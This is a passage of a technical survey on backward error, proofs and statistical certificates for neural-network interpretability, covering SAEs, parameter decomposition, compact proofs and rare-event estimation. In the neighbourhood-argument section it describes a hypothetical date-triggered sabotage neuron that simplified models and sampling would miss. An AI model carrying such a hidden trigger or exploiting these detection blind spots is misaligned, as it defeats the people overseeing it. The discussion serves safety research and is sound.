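The most complete backward error analysis of neural networks is about rounding error. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) covers feedforward networks, in which each layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix A and applies an activation function φ to each coordinate of the result.

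They assume that each addition or multiplication returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u (one part in 17 million for 32-bit arithmetic). Computing an activation function takes more steps, so its relative error can be as large as ℓu. They found that ℓ is 2 for tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1.

Computing a weighted sum of n terms involves about n roundings. Each rounding multiplies some of the terms by a number close to 1, which has the same effect as multiplying their weights by that number. The computed sum is therefore the exact sum for weights that differ from the originals by a fraction of at most about n times u, where u is the unit roundoff.

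The activation function's error arises after the weighted sum, so the analysis has to convert it into a change in φ's input. If κ is the condition number of φ at that input, an output error of ℓu corresponds to an input change of about ℓu/κ. For the whole layer, no weight has to change by a fraction of more than about

(n + ℓ/κ) × u

Dividing by κ means the least sensitive functions can have the largest backward errors. At an input of 5, tanh is nearly flat and κ is about 0.0009, so ℓ/κ is about 2,200, while a weighted sum of 500 terms contributes only 500. A backward error may not even exist. For example, raising tanh(5) by 0.01% gives a number slightly above 1, which tanh never returns for any input or weights.

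In a multilayer network, Beuzeville and colleagues treat each layer's rounding errors as changes to that layer's weights. Each layer's bound therefore contains no factors from other layers, unlike the products of Lipschitz constants in the previous section. Amplification returns only when the analyst needs the forward error, which requires multiplying by the condition number of the whole network.

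The bound assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and that none cancel. Further assumptions make it much smaller. The last column below gives the bound for a layer with 500 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, without the activation function's term and with λ = 1.

| Assumptions | Largest relative change to a weight | 500 inputs, parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | (n + ℓ/κ)u | 30 |
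| Errors in the weighted sum average to zero, whatever the earlier errors were | (λ√n + ℓ/κ)u | 1.3 |
| The same for the activation function's error | λ√(n + ℓ²/κ²) u | 1.3 |
| Random errors in the sum, and weights that behave like independent draws with mean zero | (c + ℓ/κ)u, with c about 2.5 | 0.15 |

The number λ sets the confidence level. Beuzeville and colleagues tested a network with about 900,000 weights. Under the formula, λ must be about 6.2 for 99% confidence that the second bound holds throughout this network. They set λ to 1 in their experiments, where the formula gives no guarantee, so the curves they plotted predict the error but do not bound it.

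They could not compute the true backward error to check these predictions, because that would mean searching over all possible changes to the weights and input. They used a linearized backward error instead. This replaces the network with its straight-line approximation,

ŷ − y = J × ΔA

where ŷ − y is the error in the output, ΔA lists the relevant changes, and J contains the corresponding derivatives. An optimiser then finds the solution whose largest relative change is smallest. On networks trained to classify pictures of clothing, the bound for mean-zero weights was much closer to the measured errors than the others. A convolutional network had a linearized backward error about ten times smaller than a fully connected one, but its forward error was of the same order. Its condition number was therefore about ten times larger, which cancelled the advantage.

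The theorems have an important limitation for interpretability: each one constructs the changed weights for a single input, because the rounding errors depend on the numbers in the calculation. The fully connected network has ten outputs and about 900,000 weights, so matching the computed outputs for one image means satisfying only ten equations, which many different weight changes can do. As in the squaring example, a small backward error at every input doesn't guarantee that a single nearby network reproduces the computed outputs for all inputs.

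### Adversarial examples have small backward errors

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. *Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) treats the search for one as a backward error problem, building on earlier work by Beuzeville and others. Numerical analysts look for the smallest input change that would make an inaccurate output exact, and an attacker does the same for a wrong output of their own choosing.

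Beerens and Higham attacked networks that recognise handwritten digits. In one version of the attack, each pixel could change only by a fraction of its own value, so the ink could vary but the blank background could not. The network classified an image that still looked like a 7 as an 8. The answer "8" had a small backward error, meaning that a very similar image produces it, but it was wrong.

Beerens and Higham also tested whether the condition number predicts which images are easy to attack. Over 1,000 images, its correlation with the size of the smallest attack they found, measured by ordinary length, was −0.52. Higher condition numbers went with smaller attacks, but the condition number accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in attack size. For the attacks that changed only the ink, the correlations were weaker, at −0.33 and −0.34. They suggest that this is because these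 attacks involve larger changes, for which a straight-line approximation is less accurate.

Numerical analysts can usually accept a small backward error because their data often come from measurements. If a length is uncertain by 1%, an answer that is exact for a length 0.5% away is as good as the data allow. This reasoning mostly doesn't apply to a language model, because the developer knows the prompt and the stored weights exactly. If the original model complies with a dangerous request and a slightly different model refuses, the refusal is no reassurance about the original.

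### The neighbourhood argument

A small backward error can still support a safety claim, but the argument needs more than closeness. For weights, it has four steps:

1. The simplified network computes exactly what the original architecture would compute with some other weights, B.
2. The original weights, A, lie within a distance ε of B.
3. The claim is true for every set of weights within ε of B.
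4. The claim is therefore true for A.

The same argument applies to inputs and activations. The neighbourhood is centred on the simplified version because researchers understand that version best. If establishing step 3 required analysing A directly, they wouldn't need the simplification.

Showing that the claim is true for B is much easier than step 3 but cannot replace it, because B may lack a dangerous behavior that the original network has. Suppose a neuron in the original network computes ReLU(t − 0.995), where t is 1 if a certain date appears in the prompt and stays below 0.99 otherwise. The network multiplies the result by 2,000 and adds it to the logit of a token that begins an act of sabotage. On the trigger date the logit rises by 10, which makes the token about 22,000 times as likely relative to each of the others. If B differs only in using 1 instead of 0.995, a change of about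 0.5%, the neuron never activates in B and the sabotage is gone.

The two networks agree exactly on every prompt without the date, so the fit looks perfect on ordinary text. But the claim "this model has no date-triggered sabotage" is true of the simplified network and false of the original. Step 3 fails because the original, which has the trigger, is in the neighbourhood. Compression also replaces a model's weights with nearby ones and can change safety behaviour, as a later section describes.

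One way to establish step 3 is to show that the claim holds for B with a margin that no change of size ε can eliminate. If the claim is that a refusal token has the highest logit, this means comparing its lead over the other tokens with the sensitivity of the logits to the weights. This sensitivity is another form of the Lipschitz constants in the previous section. A claim about an average over prompts is easier to support, because it can stay true even if the outcome changes on a few prompts. Step 1 must still supply the same B for every prompt in the average.

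### Splitting the weights into parts

Transcoders usually fail at step 1. An MLP that uses GELU is a smooth function, so no choice of its weights can reproduce a ReLU transcoder on every input unless the sharp corners from the transcoder's ReLUs happen to cancel. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by working with the original weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts plus a mismatch:

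W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads one direction, v, from the incoming activation and writes one direction, u. The researchers do not describe Δ as a backward error, but it fits the definition. Running the parts without Δ is the same as running the original architecture with weights W − Δ, so the weight-space backward error is at most the size of Δ. The same Δ applies to every input, a guarantee that Beuzeville and colleagues' theorems do not provide.

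They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its 24 weight matrices (excluding those that convert tokens to vectors and back) became 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use. The mean squared entry of Δ was 0.0000024. With all the parts switched on and Δ removed, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original.

Here too, mean squared error does not measure the direction of the error. A 768 × 768 matrix with an average entry of that size has a total length of about 1.2. It can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 0.09 if its entries are random, but by as much as 1.2 if they line up in a single direction.

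The parts become an explanation only when most of them can be ignored. A second network, trained alongside the parts, estimates how important each one is for each token. On average, it assigns nonzero importance to 205 parts per token, about 2% of those in use. With only these switched on, the loss rises to 2.94, so the model gives the correct next token about 20% less probability. The original model had reached that loss after 12% of its training. The explanation a researcher would read therefore has a much larger backward error than Δ, because it also leaves out the other 98% of the parts, and the omitted parts vary from token to token.

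The parts of a decomposition can sum exactly to the original weights without being meaningful. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate part for every training example, designed to give the right output on that example alone. One final part, labelled unimportant on every input, adds whatever is needed to make the sum equal the original weights. Δ is zero and the output is perfect on all the training data, but the parts are a lookup table unrelated to how the model works.

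To exclude such cases, they require the output to stay almost the same when any combination of unimportant parts is wholly or partly removed. This is a version of step 3, because the output must be right across a region of weight space, not just at a single point. Nobody can test every combination, so during training they remove parts at random and also use an adversary that searches for the most damaging removals. The adversary can also remove Δ. When they evaluated the finished decomposition, the result depended on how long the adversary searched.

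| Removal of unimportant parts | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| Random, in a random selection of the matrices | 0.24 |
| Adversarial, 20 search steps | 0.83 |
| Adversarial, 40 steps | 1.35 |
| Adversarial, 80 steps | 3.84 |
| Adversarial, 160 steps | 25.3 |
| Adversarial, 320 steps | 40.2 |

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67 when they set all the decomposed matrices to zero. The neighbourhood contains networks that behave nothing like the original.

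They argue that complete robustness would be too strict a test. Suppose 1,000 inactive parts each add 0.001 or −0.001 to some quantity at random. The total typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. An adversary that removes only the negative contributions raises it to about 0.5, although none of the parts did anything useful. They suggest testing instead whether the decomposition withstands the removals researchers would actually make, for example when editing a model.

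This is a sensible standard for editing. A user who can only send prompts cannot remove parts of the weights, so a divergence of 40 is not evidence that the model is dangerous. But the label "unimportant" is not enough to show that a mechanism is absent, because parts with that label can drastically change the output in some combinations, and the training objective covers only text from the training distribution.

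### Activations that no prompt produces

Safety claims about a deployed model are usually about prompts. To apply the neighbourhood argument in input space, a researcher needs a prompt that produces the approximate activation exactly, and such a prompt may not exist.

Prompts consist of whole tokens, so a model with a limited context length can receive only a finite number of prompts. Their activations are separate points in a continuous space. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts. The proof assumes smooth components and a finite number of gradient descent steps, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets these conditions. Nikolaou and colleagues also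 compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activation in any model they tested.

They also prove that the original prompt can be recovered from activations with small enough errors. Given the tokens so far, each possible next token would produce a different activation. If the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between any two of these activations, the correct token's activation is the closest match. A sufficiently accurate reconstruction therefore identifies the original prompt uniquely. This doesn't make the reconstruction exact, because that prompt produces the original activation, not the reconstruction.

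The distances can be very small. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two of 100,000 prompts were 0.129 apart. If next tokens can be equally close, the theorem applies only to errors up to about 0.06. The Gemma autoencoder described earlier has errors of around 58. Gemma has its own scale, but errors from this kind of reconstruction could easily be far too large for the theorem to apply.

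*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extends the result to activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It proves that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt can produce. This holds for random vectors and for the usual steering vectors, which are the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. A vector designed to match an activation from a prompt at one token almost surely fails to match one at the next token.

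No such theorem covers sparse autoencoders. The counting argument still makes an exact match unlikely, since the reconstructions are also a finite set of points and nothing in the training makes them match the activations of other prompts. Finite-precision arithmetic complicates this argument because it makes activations discrete too. Mishra and colleagues' proof does not account for this, although their experimental results also held for a model with 4-bit weights.

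The restriction to tokens causes the problem. Nikolaou and colleagues cite work showing that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective, meaning that every output vector has some input vector that produces it. If a prompt could be any list of vectors, many reconstructions might have an exact input, but that input wouldn't be text, so no user could type it.

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models with an algorithm that recovers prompts from activations one token at a time. It recovered every prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered activations, for every model and prompt. When the researchers instead chose the closest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt exactly. The models responded to the recovered prompts as they do without steering, so the nearest real prompts did not reproduce the behaviour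 under study.

When a replacement model uses an activation that no prompt produces, it might show harmful behaviour that no user could trigger, or behave safely on a reconstruction where the original model would not. It can also reach the right answer through a different computation from the original's. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering can produce a target answer without recreating the activation that normally leads to it. Transplanting that natural activation at one layer gave less than 2% of the gain from transplanting activations through all the remaining layers.

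Even if no prompt produces an activation that matches the reconstruction exactly, one may produce an activation very close to it. If the later layers process the two alike, a conclusion about one can still apply to the other. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to those of natural prompts. A low average error doesn't establish how close reconstructions come, either.

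## Proofs and certificates obtained for particular models

The bounds in the last two sections mostly use only a norm or a Lipschitz constant to describe each layer. A proof about one trained network can use its actual weights and any structure researchers have found in them. Such proofs now exist for small transformers and image classifiers. For language models with up to 8 billion parameters, researchers have produced statistical certificates, which bound the average loss at a stated confidence level.

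### A transformer that picks the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. On average, the models are correct on 99.92% of inputs.

The model's input is four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so it has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. The simplest way to prove its accuracy is to run it on all of them. This gives the exact figure but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number would multiply the number of inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that replace most of the checking with knowledge of how the model works.

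The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. Some of the weights don't fit this description. An ordinary ablation test replaces an unexplained part with zeros or an average to see whether the model still works. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, the model's accuracy was 99.93%.

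A proof needs more than setting the unexplained part of a model to zero, because zero is only one value that part could take. Gross and colleagues instead use "pessimal ablation", which sets the part to whichever values would hurt the model most. If the model still gets an input right, it must also get it right with the true values, because they can't hurt it more.

The "cubic" proof, whose length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, also saves work by grouping inputs. Attention computes a weighted average, so the model is right on the input 5, 20, 60, 31 if it is right on every input built from 60, 31 and just one of the other two numbers. The proof therefore checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. If the model fails one of these checks, the proof counts the original input as a failure, even though the model may answer it correctly.

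Shorter proofs have to assume the worst more often. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff trick" | 2^21 | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, with the direct path approximated | 2^21 | 0.633 |
| Direct path approximated, error bounded by singular values alone | 2^21 | 0.0000034 |

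Much of the loss comes from choosing the worst case for each part separately. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a logit and another adds −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but minimising each part separately gives 0 + (−10) = −10, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. The mean+diff trick moves most of the shared dependence into one term before taking the minimum, which raises the proved accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702.

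The method used to bound an error can matter more than the error itself. The direct path carries the last number straight to the output and has almost no effect on the models' answers. When Gross and colleagues approximated it with a low-rank matrix and bounded the error using the largest difference between entries in a row, they could prove an accuracy of 0.633. When they used the same kind of approximation but bounded the error using singular values alone, the proof covered only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

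Errors also build up when a proof approximates several matrices that the model multiplies together. The matrix of attention scores is such a product, and a rank-one approximation of the whole product has a small error. Approximating each factor separately would take less computation, but the proof must then allow for the worst combination of their errors. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the bound on accuracy trivial.

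Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". Nobody has a short description of the leftover parts that would rule out the worst combination, and the researchers suspect that often none exists. Products of Lipschitz constants become too large for much the same reason.

All of these proofs support claims about the average over all inputs, with every input equally likely. The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 inputs unproved, although a typical model gets only about 13,000 wrong. Such average claims don't rule out failure when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker needs only one of those 13,000.

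### Later work on compounding errors

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network, since accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simple ones give shorter proofs. A loose bound is harder to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right and the proof too pessimistic.

In one case, failed proofs did indicate wrong explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a shape. It identifies structure that earlier explanations had missed and uses it to prove bounds for a large fraction of the models studied. Many of the models without a bound did not fit the new explanation.

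Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which Gross also worked on, shows how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that reconstructs activations at many layers from a single set of features. The proof adds up the errors with the layer-sum formula described earlier. To keep the calculation short, it uses only the strongest feature at each MLP neuron and treats the other features' contributions as error.

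That error is large in ordinary crosscoders. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of the total feature contribution at a neuron. A training penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

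The penalty also reduced accuracy at the output by much more than the increase in reconstruction error suggested. At the setting that gave 80%, reconstruction error rose by 20%, but when the researchers put reconstructions of the second layer back into the model, the loss recovered was only half of what it had been without the penalty.

Gross and colleagues suggested giving up worst-case proofs and instead estimating how the unexplained parts typically behave. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has pursued this idea.

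### Circuits that provably match a model over a range of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a continuous range. Researchers usually compare the two outputs only on a sample of inputs.

Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given set leads a network to a forbidden outcome. Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so the researchers combine the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, which they call a siamese encoding. The forbidden outcome is that the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ.

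Sharing the input matters for the same reason as the mean+diff trick. Suppose the two outputs each range from 0 to 10 but never differ by more than 0.1. Separate limits on each output would prove only that they differ by at most 10. With a shared input, the verifier can use the fact that both outputs depend on the same pixels.

The researchers certify two properties:

- **Input robustness.** The circuit's output stays within δ of the network's when the pixels of certain images change by up to a fixed amount. The omitted components stay at a constant, which is zero in the experiments.
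- **Patching robustness.** The image stays the same, but the omitted components can take any values that the full network would give them on a range of other inputs. The circuit's output must still stay within δ.

Patching robustness addresses a weakness of ordinary ablation. A circuit may match the network when the omitted parts are set to zero but not when they take values that occur in normal use.

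The algorithm finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and removing components one at a time, as long as the match still holds. Hadad and colleagues compared two versions, one that tests the match on sampled inputs and one that uses the verifier. They ran the comparison on four image datasets, with 100 circuits for each. The components are neurons in the digit network, and in the others they are convolutional filters, which detect small visual patterns. The table shows the results for input robustness.

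| Images | Average circuit size (sampled / verified) | Robustness of sampled circuits | Average search time (sampled / verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet, views from a taxiing aircraft | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

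All of the verified circuits are robust by construction. On average, they need at most about three more components than the sampled circuits, so the sampled circuits were close to the right size but often lacked components that mattered for nearby images. The sampled circuits passed the check for patching robustness in 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether the omitted components were set to zero or to their mean.

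These guarantees cover every small change to the chosen images, but no other inputs. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. In text, replacing one word can change the input by a large amount, so a verified region around one prompt may contain no other prompts.

An exact match also doesn't show which mechanism the network uses. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, whose output always equals x₂. One component copies x₂. A second copies x₁, a third computes whether exactly one of the inputs is 1, and combining their outputs also gives x₂. The first component alone and the other two together are both circuits with no error on any input, but they compute x₂ differently.

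### Certificates for sparse autoencoders

Language models are too large for this kind of verification, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use a statistical certificate. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction, measure the loss on a sample of text, and derive a limit on the original model's average loss over all text of the same kind. Ignoring sampling error, the limit is

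R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + gap + Δ × η

Here R is the average loss per token in bits, M is the original model, and the proxy is the model with the SAE inserted. The three terms on the right are:

- R(proxy), the loss of the proxy when it can use only features that appeared in a separate set of calibration text.
- The gap, which is the average absolute difference between the model's loss and the loss with the SAE inserted.
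- Δ × η, where η is the chance that a new sequence needs a feature absent from the calibration text, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss.

Δ is finite only if token probabilities cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. The model's probabilities are therefore averaged equally with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, this keeps the loss between 1 and about 18 bits, so Δ is about 17.

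For the SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, which total about 7.17. Allowing for sampling error with 10,000 sequences adds 0.75 bits, giving a limit of 7.92 bits with 95% confidence.

The tests used three models and web text in sequences of 32 tokens. The next table compares several limits, all in bits. The "direct" limit is the original model's measured loss plus an allowance for sampling error, and does not use the SAE. The "strict" limit uses the SAE and has to hold at once for every possible set of features of the same size.

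| Model | Sequences | Measured loss | Direct limit | SAE limit | Strict SAE limit | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a limit non-vacuous if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. This standard is low, since a predictor that used only token frequencies would also meet it. They chose the sample sizes in the table because the strict limit first met the standard at those sizes.

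The direct limit is tighter for every model. The researchers acknowledge this, as they did in an earlier version of the method, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. They argue that a direct limit doesn't show whether the SAE preserves the model's behaviour. But the gap already measures this, and the certificate effectively counts it twice. If the SAE makes predictions worse, the proxy's loss is roughly the model's loss plus the gap, and the formula adds the gap again. At layer 30, the model's loss plus twice the gap is 5.29 + 2 × 0.92 = 7.13, nearly all of the 7.17.

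The comparison across layers of Llama-3-8B is more informative. The fourth column gives the sum of the three terms, which is the best limit possible with unlimited test data. The last column gives the first tested sample size at which the strict limit beat uniform guessing.

| Layer | Gap (bits) | Same most likely token | Sum of the three terms (bits) | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 | Never |
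| 8 | 9.86 | 0.0% | 25.24 | Never |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 19.32 | Never |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 | Never |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 | 150,000 |
| 28 | 2.56 | 49.6% | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

Inserting the SAE at layer 4 raises the model's loss from 5.3 to 15.7 bits, close to the loss from uniform guessing. The certificate's limit of 26 bits is higher than any loss the model could have. Even at layer 30, the reconstruction changes the most likely next token a third of the time.

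Early layers could do worse because their reconstructions are less accurate, or because more layers follow and amplify the error. To separate these explanations, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the original activation and its reconstruction forward by the same number of layers from each starting layer, then measured the KL divergence. If the number of remaining layers were the only cause, the divergence after one or two layers would be similar for every starting layer.

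The errors varied by layer. At layers 4 and 8, they were substantial at the start and grew severely within one or two layers. At layers 12 to 20, they started smaller and built up over more layers. At layers 24 to 30, they started small and hardly grew. Both explanations are therefore partly right for this model. In GPT-2 Small, the SAE limit depended much less on the layer.

Some of the damage may come from how the researchers used the SAEs. They kept only the 64 strongest features for each token (a rule called TopK) so that all three models would have the same number, but its designers trained the Llama SAE to use 192. At layer 30, keeping 128 features instead of 64 cut the number of sequences needed for the strict limit from about 5,000 to 1,000, while keeping 16 raised it to about 774,000. The layer comparison used 64 throughout, so the gap of 10.4 bits at layer 4 may overstate the error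 the SAE would have with 192 features.

### Why limits on average loss miss rare behaviour

One of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's tests shows how little the average loss depends on rare features. They removed every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in 2.24 million tokens, about 14% of the dictionary. More than 88% of test sequences then needed at least one missing feature, but the proxy's average loss changed by only 0.0001 bits. The term for missing features, however, increased sharply and made the certificate vacuous.

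The same is true of rare behaviour. A model's loss on any sequence can vary by at most about 17 bits under this method. If a model behaves differently on 1 in 100,000 sequences, the average changes by at most

17 / 100,000 = 0.00017 bits

This is over 5,000 times smaller than the gap at layer 30 and far below the sampling error. With 10,000 sequences, the direct limit allows about 0.2 bits for sampling error, and reducing that to 0.00017 bits would take about 15 billion sequences. Even then, the loss measures only how well a model predicts existing text, so a harmful behaviour that appears only when the model writes its own text might not affect it.

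Counting failures directly works better. If each output has a probability p of being a failure, the chance of seeing none in N independent samples is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. With no failures in N samples, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

3 / N

After 10,000 samples without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 failures a day for a model that handles 10 million conversations daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion samples without a failure. These bounds hold only if the samples resemble the conversations the model will have.

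*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. It notes that such events can become nearly certain when enough people use a model.

### Estimating rare outputs

Researchers can estimate the probability of a rare event with importance sampling, in which they draw inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and weight each result to correct for the change. If they make every triggering input 10,000 times as likely, an event with a probability of one in a million occurs about once in 100 samples, and each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of an event.

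In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compared two ways of estimating the probability of a rare output from small transformers. One was importance sampling. The other was to fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolate to the rare output. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

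*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* breaks a rare event into stages and multiplies their conditional probabilities. For example, nine stages with a probability of 1/10 each give one in a billion, and each stage is common enough to sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) looks for rare outputs from a fixed prompt. An ideal guide for this search would give the probability, after each token, that the event will eventually happen, but its value before the first token is the unknown probability that the search is meant to estimate.

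These methods need some way to find the event or recognise progress towards it. The date trigger in the previous section adds exactly zero to the output on every other date, so a search that uses only outputs could not detect that it was close. Importance sampling that never reached the trigger date would estimate the event's probability as zero.

ARC hopes to avoid this problem by estimating probabilities from the weights, without running the model on any input. In *Competing with sampling*, it sets the goal of estimating, much more accurately than sampling can, how often a model would cause a catastrophe.

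ARC reported its first success in May 2026, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The method starts with a description of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes it. It treats the activations as approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped) and tracks the most important deviations from that shape. Unlike pessimal ablation, it doesn't assume that unexplained parts combine in the worst way, and it produces an estimate of typical behaviour rather than a proof.

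On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The gain was greater for rare events. With roughly the computation needed to run N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. For example, with the computation needed for 10,000 samples, it could sometimes estimate a probability of about one in a million, whereas 10,000 samples without a failure would only show that the probability is below 3 in 10,000.

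So far, this works only for networks with random weights. Training can create specific patterns that the Gaussian description does not capture, possibly including a hidden trigger. ARC proposes telling the method which patterns to track and updating that information at each training step, but has not yet shown that this works. Depth is another difficulty. In 2026, ARC and the machine-learning competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest for better methods, with a $100,000 prize pool. The final phase, which closed on 17 October, used random networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

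Even tiny trained networks remain difficult to analyze. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters.

### Bounding the effect of discarded detail

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal of worst-case guarantees and proposes adapting renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at different levels of detail. A physicist can predict how a magnet behaves without tracking every atom, because most differences between individual atoms have no effect at larger scales.

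Renormalisation is a method of repeatedly averaging out fine detail and calculating how the description changes. Physicists call a small difference irrelevant if it shrinks as this is repeated. For example, a difference that halves at each step is about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. One that grows by half each time is 58 times larger after ten steps and has to stay in the description. Like a condition number, this classification depends on how an error changes later, not only on its initial size.

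Greenspan and colleagues hope to find similar scales inside neural networks. SAEs already show something like them. A small SAE may have a single feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. If researchers could show that fine detail has a limited effect on coarser behaviour, they could leave that detail out and still have a guarantee. This would address the compounding errors in Gross and colleagues' proofs, where worst-case bounds have to allow for growth in every leftover part.

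The paper is a research agenda and doesn't prove such a limit for any network. Physicists know which scales to use, such as distance or energy, but Greenspan and colleagues expect that researchers still have to discover the right scales for a neural network. They also leave open which measurements would correspond to safety.

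## Experiments that run the model on its reconstruction

Even without a useful bound, researchers can measure how a reconstruction changes a particular model's output. They replace an activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and compare the next-token probabilities with those from an ordinary run. This shows how strongly the later layers respond to an error that a real tool makes.

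A single KL divergence from such a run is hard to interpret because a value of 0.1 could come from a long error in a direction that has little effect on the later layers, or from a short error in a direction that affects them strongly. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare the result with that of a second error of the same length in a different direction.

### Reconstruction errors and random errors

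In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared sparse autoencoder reconstruction errors with random errors of the same size in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. For each of about 2 million tokens, Gurnee measured the length of the reconstruction error, moved the original activation the same distance in a random direction, and ran the rest of the model on both the reconstruction and the randomly moved activation. The reconstructions disrupted the model's output much more, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as that of the random errors, depending on the layer. The gap in loss was similar.

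Gurnee tested several explanations for why autoencoder reconstructions produced a higher KL divergence than random errors did. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but this shrinkage did not cause the gap. A few extreme tokens did not cause it either, since the whole distribution of KL divergences was higher. Gurnee also tested whether errors at neighbouring tokens reinforce each other, as random errors would not, by replacing the activation at only one token in each of 16,000 passages. The KL divergence at that token was still more than twice as high as with a random error.

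The gap was smaller for autoencoders trained on the output of attention sublayers, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Replacing one sublayer's output changes only that sublayer's contribution, while the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, all of which changes when the stream is replaced.

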